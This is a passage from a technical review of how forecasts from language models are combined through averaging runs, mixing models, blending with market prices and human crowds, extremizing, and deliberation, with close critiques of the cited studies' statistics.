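GPT-5.1 gained more than twice as much from averaging as the AIA Forecaster, mainly because its runs were noisier. A typical GPT-5.1 run was about ten percentage points from the system's long-run average, compared with seven for the AIA Forecaster. A large gain from averaging can therefore be a sign that the individual forecasts are erratic. A forecaster that gave the true probability every time would gain nothing from averaging.

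These gains also don't measure how much of the model's own variation remains after alignment. Agents that run their own searches find different articles, so their forecasts would differ even if the model always drew the same conclusion from the same evidence. Giving every run the same articles would isolate the model's own variation.

Having a model combine the forecasts does not reliably improve on their mean. When Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts and produce its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean's 0.1140. When it had to pick the best of the ten, it scored 0.1191. They concluded from its reasoning that a model doing this gives too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that could run new searches did better, at 0.1125, but its lead of 0.0015 over the mean is small, slightly less than the difference between the two figures they report for a single run on these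 questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199.

The agents' reasoning seems to contain information missing from their probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of logically related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, more than averaging ten runs did. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the small model improved the score by only 2.7%.

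### More randomness or another model

Research presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on AI agents, found that varying the models in an ensemble helps but raising the temperature does not, even though a higher temperature makes a model's runs differ more.

The formula for repeated runs suggests why. If a higher temperature doubled the AIA Forecaster's variance between runs without changing its long-run average, the diversity term would also double, but a single run's score would worsen from 0.1182 to 0.1229 and the score of a ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1145. The extra disagreement is noise that ten runs don't fully average out. A different model has a different long-run average, so adding it can lower the limit that the score approaches as more runs are averaged.

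Raising the temperature could still help if it brought back an informative minority answer that training had made rare, because the long-run average would then move closer to the truth. A base model's more varied answers could help under the same condition.

### Five models and 101 teams

The most direct evidence for mixing models comes from the Mantic study by Aitchison and colleagues. Replacing Grok 4 worsened the ensemble's score by about 1.7 points, more than replacing any other member did. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built and scored the ensembles.

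One of their main findings, that the best team of five forecasts never takes all of them from one model, was guaranteed by their rule that no model could supply more than three. Their tests of continuous weights are more informative because one model could receive all the weight. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while moving weight to the forecast-trained gpt-oss-120b gained about 2.7. The best mix of these three models gave gpt-oss-120b 56% of the weight.

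The "five forecasts" are weights. The researchers ran each model three times on each question and used the average of those runs in every team, so counting a model's forecast twice doubles its influence without adding a new run. The experiment therefore shows which models should get weight, but it does not compare the benefit of another run with that of another model.

The small number of questions makes the individual contributions uncertain. The score for each question is

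points = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome)

If an event happens, raising the forecast from 20% to 70% adds 181 points to the score on that question, or 1.6 points to the average over 113 questions. Grok's whole contribution could therefore come from one or two questions. The measure also can't be negative, because it subtracts the score of the best team without a given model from the score of the best team overall. A model that is on the best team by luck will still appear to contribute something.

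Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok's forecasts differ because its pretraining was different, though they call this speculative. Different post-training would explain it equally well. The researchers gathered the news for each question in advance and put it into fixed prompts, so all the models probably read the same material. If so, the difference comes from the models themselves, but only forecasts from Grok's base version could show which stage of training produced it.

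### Two weaker models against a stronger one

A more demanding test is whether an ensemble can beat a model that is better than all its members. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used stored ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, all of them aligned, judging by their names. They formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models, each with at least 1,000 questions that every model in the group had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They learned each pair's weights on half the questions and scored the pair on the other half.

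In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. This overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers found the winning pairs by looking at the test results, and a group of 18 models offers 136 pairs to choose from. Of all the pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model with learned weights and 6% did so with equal weights. Larger ensembles added little, as the number of groups with at least one such ensemble was 12 with three members and 11 with four or five.

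Another result from the same experiment is better evidence that aligned models still differ in useful ways. With equal weights, 66% of the pairs scored at least as well as their better member. A plain average involves no fitting, so this can only come from disagreement between the two models. However, the 1,121 pairs share many members, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

Peng and colleagues did not require the two learned weights to add up to 1, so the weights can lower the forecasts as well as combine them. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a weight of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with 0.23. If both models give an event a 60% chance, the combined forecast is 41%. The fitted rule lowers every forecast by about a third, which helps if the models usually put probabilities too high.

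In that group, 27 of the 28 pairs beat the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, but only 2 did when Peng and colleagues weighted the log-odds of the same forecasts instead of the probabilities. Small weights pull a forecast towards zero when applied to probabilities, but towards 50% when applied to log-odds. This suggests that much of the gain came from correcting a shared bias towards Yes.

The weights in other groups fit this explanation. In all five groups that Peng and colleagues single out for large gains, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In the seven groups that include models from late 2025 or later, the sum is between 0.99 and 1.06, so the fitting hardly rescaled the forecasts and any gain comes from combining the models.

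The researchers corrected each weaker model's calibration separately to check whether rescaling explained the results. The best corrected model matched the strongest one in 7 of the 16 groups, and matched the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond rescaling, but the comparison favours the pairs because a group contains many more pairs than single models. The researchers also never corrected the strongest model, so part of the pairs' success comes from comparing a corrected forecast with an uncorrected one.

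The random split of the questions may also favor the learned weights. Both halves cover the same period, so the weights can adapt to the share of questions that resolved Yes in that period. Someone forecasting new questions has to learn the weights from earlier ones, for which that share may have been different.

Success also depends on how good the strongest model is. Learned pairs did particularly well on questions about finance, where the strongest models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, at best moderately better than always forecasting 50%. On politics, the strongest models scored between 0.075 and 0.111, which left much less room for improvement.

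### When the average knows nothing

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had fifteen models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, give probabilities for questions from the prediction market Manifold without using search. Douven fitted two rules for combining the probabilities on 160 questions resolved before September 2025, then tested them on 94 resolved afterwards, whose answers none of the models could have seen in training. One rule was a logistic regression, which adds up the models' probabilities with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. The other was a small neural network.

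| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of ranking a Yes question above a No question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 | 49.8% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 65.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63.3% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |

The plain mean scored much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and it ranked the questions no better than chance. Both learned rules beat every individual model, but only the logistic regression beat the constant forecast, and only by 0.009. The logistic regression beat the mean by 0.072, but always answering 50% beat the mean by 0.063, so most of that improvement was available without using the models.

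Moving all forecasts towards 50% leaves their order unchanged, so something else must explain the improved ranking. The logistic regression gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so its forecast falls when one of those models gives a higher probability. Negative weights can cancel a shared error. If two models are both 20 points too high on a question, subtracting one forecast from the other removes the error. The differences between models may therefore contain some information about the outcomes even when their average contains none. The evidence for this is modest, because with 94 questions the ranking figures have a standard error of about six percentage points.

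Douven also searched for a simple formula that approximates the neural network. One candidate used only two models. It subtracted Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converted the difference into a forecast with the logistic function. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, which Douven takes as a strong indication that the gain comes from a few complementary patterns of error. But the function turns any difference between two probabilities into a forecast between 27% and 73%, and staying near 50% was enough to score well on this test. The neural network had also trained on some of the 94 questions.

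Douven's other argument for diversity is that the logistic regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less like other models' errors. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy. With fifteen models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

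The weights may not carry over to new questions. Some of the models had probably seen answers to the earlier questions in training, so the rules' weights reflected memory as well as forecasting skill. Douven points out that this should have handicapped the rules on the later questions, which makes their advantage over the mean more impressive.

### When the best model beats the ensemble

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that no ensemble beat the best single model in a tournament where language models ranked new ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise.

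This does not contradict the gains elsewhere, because beating the best member is much harder than beating the average one. For two forecasters with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, where the second is weaker and has weight w, the ambiguity decomposition becomes

ensemble's score = (1 − w)B₁ + wB₂ − w(1 − w)d²

Here d² is the average squared distance between their forecasts. With equal weights, the pair beats the stronger forecaster only if d² is more than twice the difference between their scores. With the best weights, d² only has to exceed the difference itself.

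In the silicon crowd, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and Claude 2 scored 0.21. Their plain average would have beaten GPT-4 only if their forecasts typically differed by more than 35 percentage points. With the best weights, 25 points would have been enough. If two models are equally accurate, any disagreement makes their average better than either model.

This accounts for much of the difference between the studies. Runs of one model have the same expected accuracy, so averaging them reliably helps. In the Mantic study, the five models' individual scores were within a few points of one another, so Grok's unusual forecasts could help. The silicon crowd combined GPT-4 with models that did no better than always forecasting 50%, and it weighted every answer equally. Learned weights can limit the damage from weak members, as they did for many of Peng and colleagues' pairs, but only if past questions are a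 good guide to future ones.

Comparing an ensemble with the best single model is also somewhat unfair because, as with the COVID-19 models, nobody knows in advance which model will be best. A long record of accuracy makes it easier to pick the best model.

A base model that was less accurate than the other members could likewise make a plain average worse while improving a weighted one. So even if an experiment found no gain from adding a base model with equal weight, the model might still improve a weighted average.

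## What language models add to human crowds and markets

Two language models that make nearly the same forecasts may both differ from a human crowd. A model that adds little to an ensemble of other models could therefore improve one made up of people or market prices. The clearest example comes from prediction markets, where combining the market price with forecasts from a less accurate AI system was more accurate than the price alone.

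### Next to a market price

Alur and colleagues chose 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. They put each market's question to the AIA Forecaster at five dates, for a total of 1,610 test questions. The blend of market price and system forecast that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone (lower is better).

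A constrained regression set the weights. It finds the blend of price and forecast with the lowest Brier score, on the condition that neither weight is negative and that the two add up to 1. The best weight for the system is

w = average of (outcome − price) × (forecast − price) ÷ average of (forecast − price)²

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1. The weight is positive when the price tends to miss in the direction of the system's disagreement. If the price is 40% and the system's forecast is 60%, a weight of 0.33 gives a blend of 47%. Because the weights add up to 1, the regression cannot simply scale every forecast down, as Peng and colleagues' weights could. To score the blend fairly, the researchers fitted the weights on all the questions except one, applied them to that one, and repeated this for every question.

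The scores and the weight together imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 21 percentage points. In a later test on open markets, the difference was about 23 points. Alur and colleagues treat closeness to the price in that test as a sign of accuracy, but the closer a forecast is to the price, the less it can add to it. With a 21-point difference, a simple average of the forecast and the price would have scored about 0.107, so the gain hardly depends on finding the exact weight.

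The gain itself is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, but the five questions about each market, asked on different dates, share one outcome. If the calculation treated them as independent, the interval is too narrow. In the worst case, if the extra dates add no information, the correct interval would be about 2.2 times as wide and would include zero.

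Tao and colleagues' blend of models and market prices did worse than the market alone, probably because their models trailed the market by more than the AIA Forecaster did. The AIA Forecaster trailed it by 0.015, while the best of Tao and colleagues' four main models trailed it by 0.041. With a gap that large, the model's forecasts would have had to differ from the market price by more than 20 points for any blend of the two to beat the price alone.

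On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 in a version that appears to have had the market price in its prompt, and 0.085 without the price. Lower is better, so the price helped through the system's reasoning. Blending the price into the first version's forecasts seemed to add nothing further. If the forecasts made without the price differed from it by 21 points, as on the liquid markets, the regression would give the price more than a third of the weight.

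Combining the system with human experts looks more promising, because they are about equally accurate. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.111. Their simple average, which Alur and colleagues do not report, would beat both if the two forecasts typically differed by more than about eight percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would allow a test of the combination with current models.

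### Using only what the human forecast lacks

A model's forecast usually repeats much of what a person already believes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, separate out the rest. They first correct the human forecasts for calibration, then remove the part of the model's forecast that the human one predicts:

new part = model's forecast − k × human forecast

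combined forecast = human forecast + b × new part

Each forecast is measured from its own average. The number k is how much the model's forecast typically rises when the human forecast rises by one point, and b is the weight given to the new part, which is the part of the model's forecast that the human forecast doesn't predict. Suppose k is 0.8, the human forecast is 20 points above its average, and the model's is 26 points above its own. The human forecast predicts 16 of those 26 points (0.8 × 20), so the new part is 10 points. If b is 0.3, the combined forecast is three points higher than the human one.

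With enough resolved questions, anyone can estimate b. Byun and Wilder prove that the model then helps whenever its new part has any correlation with the truth. The difficulty comes with a new model or an unfamiliar kind of question, where nobody knows how accurate the model is. In that case a positive b is certain to help only if

shared error < model's link with the truth × share of noise in the human forecasts

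If the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth is 0.04, and a quarter of the variation in the human forecasts is noise, then the largest plausible covariance between the human's and the model's errors must be below 0.01. This limit is stricter when the model joins a more accurate crowd, because that crowd's forecasts contain less noise. When the human's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, any model whose forecast has a positive covariance with the truth meets the limit.

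Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 with human experts on 181 ForecastBench questions and found an error correlation of 0.963. Adding GPT-5 to the calibrated human forecasts left their error unchanged at 0.154. The data behind these results are odd, which weakens them as evidence that the model had nothing to add. Before calibration, the experts' average squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, both far worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Alur and colleagues report 0.111 for superforecasters on the same benchmark. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to take a contrarian view, its error fell to 0.216. Forecasts that improve this much when reversed must mostly have been on the wrong side of 50%, so the data may pair some forecasts with the wrong outcomes. Such a fault would affect the errors of both the experts and GPT-5 and push their correlation towards 1.

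Their second test looks sounder. People and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.216. Calibration alone halved the human error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052, and adding the model reduced it by a further 3%. With the contrarian prompt, the model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.338, and adding these less accurate forecasts reduced the calibrated human error by 6% instead of 3%. However, this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset that turned the correlation negative, and a difference of three percentage points across 43 experiments could be chance.

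### Showing the model the crowd's forecast

Researchers can show a model the crowd's forecast and let it revise its own, instead of combining the two afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the second study of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Each model forecast the 31 tournament questions three times, giving a range whose midpoint counted as the forecast. The researchers then told the model the human median and asked it to update as it thought appropriate, warning it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

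| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After the model saw the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Seeing the median improved the models' accuracy by 17–28%, and both models changed their forecasts more when they had started further from it. But averaging the models' forecasts with the median was more accurate still. The differences between the last two rows were statistically significant, although the tests counted three runs on one question as three independent results, which overstates the certainty. The comparison was also not planned in advance.

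The experiment shows that the crowd improved the models, but it doesn't show the reverse. The human median scored 0.19 in the first study. The second study used later medians, which were more accurate, and the paper gives no separate score for them. They may have been as accurate as the averages.

Newer systems may make better use of a crowd's forecast. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 when it could read the market price, which scored 0.096 by itself. Averaging the price with the forecast made without it would have matched 0.075 only if the two typically differed by 25 percentage points, somewhat more than they did on the liquid markets. The comparison covers only 76 questions, so it is weak evidence that reading the price now beats averaging.

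People can also benefit from seeing a model's forecasts. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people more accurate even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study does not establish why. Whether people see the model's forecast or the model sees theirs, the revised forecast partly reflects the one that was shown, so averaging the two gives the shown forecast more weight than intended. Whoever runs the ensemble can control that weight by collecting the forecasts separately.

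### Mixed groups of people and models

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, measured how much more varied people are than models, on a task other than forecasting. They gave 18 language models a task that people had done in an earlier experiment, which was to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered, for example by swapping "men" and "women". The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%.

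They measured similarity with Yule's Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) ÷ (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

If two people are both right on 45 headlines out of 100, both wrong on 25, and each right alone on 15, Q is (1,125 − 225) ÷ (1,125 + 225) = 0.67. Q averaged 0.39 among people and 0.86 among models. Q tends to be larger than an ordinary correlation, and for pairs with typical accuracy, these averages correspond to correlations of about 0.2 and 0.55 in whether the two members answer correctly. At those correlations, even a very large group of people would be equivalent to at most five independent members, and a very large group of models to fewer than two.

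In mixed groups the average Q was 0.55, which covers pairs of people and pairs of models as well as mixed pairs. If half of a group of eight were people, that average would imply a Q of about 0.49 between a person and a model. A person and a model would then be slightly more alike than two people, but far less alike than two models. Adding a model to a human crowd would mainly improve accuracy, while a group of models would benefit from a person mainly through added variety.

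| Group of eight | Plain average | One learned weight per member | Learned weights that vary by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best exam scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and models with the best exam scores | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

With a plain average, adding people to randomly chosen models made the group slightly less accurate. Adding people helped when the researchers picked the models by their scores on the MMLU exam. Part of that gain may come from leaving out weaker models, since a mixed group has room for fewer models. Groups made up only of models became less accurate as weaker models joined, which fits this explanation. Weights that varied with the headline's topic (age, ethnicity or gender) helped people most, since different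 people were good at different topics.

Combining people and models does not always help. In the Kickstarter tournament, the combinations also failed to beat the best model. The results on headlines may overstate the models' ability, because some of the genuine headlines could have been in their training text, and that kind of memory would not help them forecast a future event.

### Towards human errors or away from them

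Alignment could make a model's errors more like those of human forecasters. If raters prefer familiar stories, they may teach the model the expectations that mislead people. Alignment could also make the errors less alike, if base models share people's biases, as Binz and colleagues suggest, and later training removes them. The base models' success at predicting people's choices in repeated games does not settle whether they share those biases, because a model can predict that a player will hold a grudge without sharing the player's misjudgement of an election.

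None of these studies isolates the effect of alignment, because the models they combined with people or prices all appear to be aligned. OpenAI's o3, which Alur and colleagues call a "base model", is a finished reasoning model. They suspect that RLHF causes hedging, such as a forecast of 60% when the true probability is 85%, but did not test a pre-RLHF version of the model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the models' biases somewhat resembled those of the Metaculus community, but it also had no base model for comparison.

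Hedging alone would make a model's forecasts differ more from a crowd's without adding information. If a model's forecast were always halfway between the crowd's forecast and 50%, the two would differ by 20 points whenever the crowd was at 90%. But the new part of the model's forecast, as defined in Byun and Wilder's method, would be zero on every question, because the crowd's forecast would predict the model's exactly.

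If alignment does remove human biases, its effect on a model's value would depend on the other members of the ensemble. A base model that kept those biases could add variety to an ensemble of aligned models, but it would repeat the mistakes of a human crowd. The aligned version of that model might add little to the other aligned models but more to the crowd.

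## Whether better aggregation can undo the damage

Aggregation can correct for a model that is consistently too cautious or too confident, but it can't recover evidence that the forecasts no longer reflect. The usual correction, extremizing, improved the AIA Forecaster more than averaging ten runs did. Extremizing also improves human forecasts, so this improvement doesn't show that it repairs damage from alignment.

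### Distorted forecasts and lost information

Suppose alignment halves the log-odds of every forecast a model makes. A forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%. Anyone who knows this can recover the original forecasts by doubling the log-odds. The correction is monotone, meaning it changes the numbers but keeps their order.

Suppose instead that a base model correctly gives half of a set of events an 80% chance and the other half 40%, while its aligned version gives all of them 60%. The aligned model is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the base model (lower is better). Adjusting the aligned model's forecasts can't improve them, because any rule that receives only the number 60% must treat both halves alike. Another member of the ensemble may still distinguish them.

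A severe distortion can also destroy information. For example, the overconfident model that Turtel and colleagues trained gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A correction could raise all of the model's 0% forecasts to 5%, but it couldn't separate the well-founded ones from the unfounded ones.

Even perfect forecasters leave out information when they report only a probability. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) compares an ideal aggregator that has all the forecasters' evidence with one that has only their forecasts. In one of its examples, a change in the evidence changes the correct combined probability but leaves both forecasts the same. Averages and learned weights use only the forecasts, so they can't respond to such a change.

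### How alignment can be blamed for opposite faults

Alignment has been blamed both for making models overconfident and for making them hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports the first claim with its finding that models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. A reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty. Alur and colleagues, however, call RLHF the likely cause of forecasts that stay too close to 50%.

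Both can be right, because a model's wording and its stated probability are separate outputs. A model can argue without hedging and still give a probability of 65%. The same stated probability can also be overconfident or too cautious, depending on how much the model knows. A model that always gives 75% to the outcome it favours is overconfident if it is right 65% of the time and too cautious if it is right 85% of the time. Better search results could raise its accuracy from 65% to 85% without any change in the model.

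The wording of a prompt can exaggerate a model's calibration error. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. GPT-5.2 had the largest calibration error, 0.395. The prompt asked first for a Yes or No and then for the model's confidence that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence above 50% on 299 of the questions, although only 40% resolved Yes.

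GPT-5.2 must often have answered No and then given its confidence in that No. If those numbers were all probabilities of Yes, it would have expected Yes almost every time and been right on about 40% of the questions, but its Yes-or-No answers were right on 65%. If they were instead its confidence in whichever answer it gave, its confidence averaged 80%, 15 points above its accuracy. That is still overconfidence, but much less than the calibration error suggests.

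Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, since it put 177 questions below 50%. Its calibration error was 0.120, and its extreme forecasts were too extreme, since events it put below 10% happened 19% of the time and events it put above 90% happened 70% of the time. Alur and colleagues describe the opposite fault in a system that searches, and the difference may be because Claude's prompt contained no news.

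### The AIA Forecaster's correction

Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which changes a forecast's log-odds by a fixed rule:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

A value of a above 1 extremizes the forecast, and b shifts every forecast up or down. They set a to √3 (about 1.73) and b to zero. This raises the log-odds of a 70% forecast from 0.85 to 1.47, which corresponds to a forecast of 81%. On their ForecastBench questions, the adjustment improved the Brier score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0042 gained by averaging the runs.

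Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two. Alur and colleagues fixed the multiplier at √3 in advance, instead of learning it from past questions, to avoid fitting it too closely to one benchmark. When they fitted the correction on other questions from the same benchmark, the score was 0.1071, slightly better than with √3. Fitting it on a different benchmark gave a score of 0.1104, so the correction still helped, but only a little more than half as much.

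Superforecasters needed nearly the same correction as language models, although Alur and colleagues treat hedging as a bias of the models. The superforecasters' median scored best with a multiplier of 1.72, and the AIA Forecaster scored best with 2.27. Superforecasters have not been through RLHF, so something else must explain most of the need to extremize. The difference between the two multipliers might come from hedging by the models or from chance.

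Alur and colleagues' two examples of hedging are not strong evidence either. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it rose. The model had estimated that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% looks reasonable. In the other, o3 lowered its probability that a swimming record would stand from 98% to 97%, explicitly as a hedge. That is the behaviour they have in mind, but it worsened the Brier score by only 0.0005.

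When Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to forecasts from GPT-5.1, a newer system, it made them worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also magnified contradictions. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the correction raises each to 67%, so their sum goes from 120% to 134%. Across the pairs of opposite questions in the test, the average squared inconsistency rose by 61%.

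### Why an average needs extremizing anyway

The average of several good forecasts tends to be too cautious, even if no member of the ensemble hedges. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this partly to the limits of the probability scale. A forecast near 0% or 100% has more room to err towards the middle than towards the nearer end. For example, forecasts of 79%, 95% and 99% are evenly spaced in log-odds, but their mean is only 91%. The median, 95%, avoids this problem.

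The second cause affects the median too. Each forecaster stays cautious because they lack information that others in the group may have. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. If someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads, the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. The right combined forecast is still 2/3 if two forecasters both saw this flip, but it is 4/5 if each saw a different flip of the same coin and both flips landed heads.

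Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so their average is also 2/3. That average is correct if they share all their evidence, so the right multiplier on its log-odds is 1. If they share none, the correct forecast is 4/5, which requires a multiplier of 2. The forecasts alone don't show which case applies. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a continuous range between such cases, in which the best rule extremizes more as the forecasters share less information.

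Extremizing has worked well on forecasts from large groups of people. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a rule with one adjustable number to combine forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. The rule did better than several widely used methods.

The value √3 comes from a theoretical result about a somewhat different problem. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers experts who estimate a quantity such as GDP growth. The aggregator knows the prior, which is the estimate someone would make without the experts' evidence, and multiplies the distance between the prior and the experts' average by a fixed factor. Neyman and Roughgarden choose the factor to guarantee a reasonable result across many possible patterns of shared evidence, and it approaches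 √3 as the number of experts grows. It need not be the best factor for any particular group.

Moving a forecast away from the prior can shift it in the opposite direction from moving it away from 50%. If similar events happen 20% of the time and the average forecast is 40%, Neyman and Roughgarden's rule with a factor of √3 raises the forecast to 55%, while the AIA Forecaster's rule lowers it to 33%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also recommends measuring from the base rate. Its method makes the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and does so more often when the members' forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate.

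### What extremizing does to a shared error

Runs of one model share their training and often find the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have studied a question separately. Their average should therefore need a smaller extremizing multiplier. If the shared evidence is wrong, extremizing increases the error. Suppose ten runs all trust a mistaken news report and give 70% to an event whose true chance is 30%. Their average is also 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.37. Extremizing moves it to 81% and worsens the expected score to 0.47.

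Alignment could raise the best extremizing multiplier by making each model hedge, but could also lower it by making the models rely on the same considerations, so that their agreement is weaker evidence. A multiplier fitted to past questions reflects the combined effect, so researchers can't use it to work out how much hedging or shared reasoning alignment has caused. The multiplier may also become too strong when a developer replaces the ensemble's members with newer models that are more alike.

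### Different distortions in different models

A single correction for the whole ensemble works best if all the members have the same distortion. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that post-training can push models in opposite directions. They asked eleven base models and their chat versions about 60 short scenarios, such as whether someone would pass an exam. Each model separately estimated the probabilities of success and failure. The score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a consistent model gets zero.

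Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism, but swapping the probabilities of success and failure doesn't change the sum. A model scores +10 whether it gives 80% to success and 30% to failure or the reverse. The score therefore measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, a tendency similar to the lean towards Yes in many models' forecasts.

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost perfectly consistent, while Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. Only about 60% of the answers from the base versions of the two largest Llama models were usable. The scenarios had no real outcomes, so the results don't show which version of a model was more accurate.

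If forecasts behave the same way, each model needs its own correction before averaging. A simple remedy for this particular fault is to ask separately for the probabilities of success and failure, then average the first answer with 100% minus the second. A model that gives 56% to both would then forecast a 50% chance of success. This cancels the lean if it is equally large for both wordings, but it adds no information about the event.

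### Letting models read each other's reasoning

Models that share their reasoning as well as their probabilities can pass on evidence that the probabilities leave out. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. In groups of three, models forecast independently, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups contained three copies of one of these models. In some groups all members received the same background information, while in others each member received a different part of it.

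| Group | Information | Log score before | Log score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, and each score is for the median of the three forecasts. Reading each other's reasoning therefore improved the mixed groups' scores by 0.020, or about 4%, beyond what the median had already provided. The copies gained nothing, as expected if they had mostly reached the same conclusions for the same reasons.

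The evidence is moderate. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons, and a strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. The difference between the results for mixed groups and for copies matters more here than either result alone. When the models shared the same information, this difference was 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. When the information was divided among them, it was only about one standard error. The background information made no significant difference to accuracy, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether models gain by pooling separate facts.

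In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models discuss their forecasts. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first forecast 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup independently, without search. They then joined group chats of up to ten rounds, with messages averaging seven words, and tried to agree on a winner and a probability. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts beat the average of the twelve independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of Polymarket's prices, though 44 events are too few to rule out a real difference.

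Gemini on its own was more accurate than the groups, so the conversations may have helped partly by moving the other two models towards Gemini. Learned weights could achieve a similar effect by giving Gemini more influence. The conversations may also have helped by making the models more confident in the favourites, which won 35 times out of 44. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the groups with a plain average but not an extremized one, so their result doesn't separate these explanations from a real exchange of evidence. They found that conversation did not help groups of copies of the same model on two other tasks, counting disks in a jar and reviewing papers, but they did not test such groups on the football forecasts.

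### What a model's activations contain

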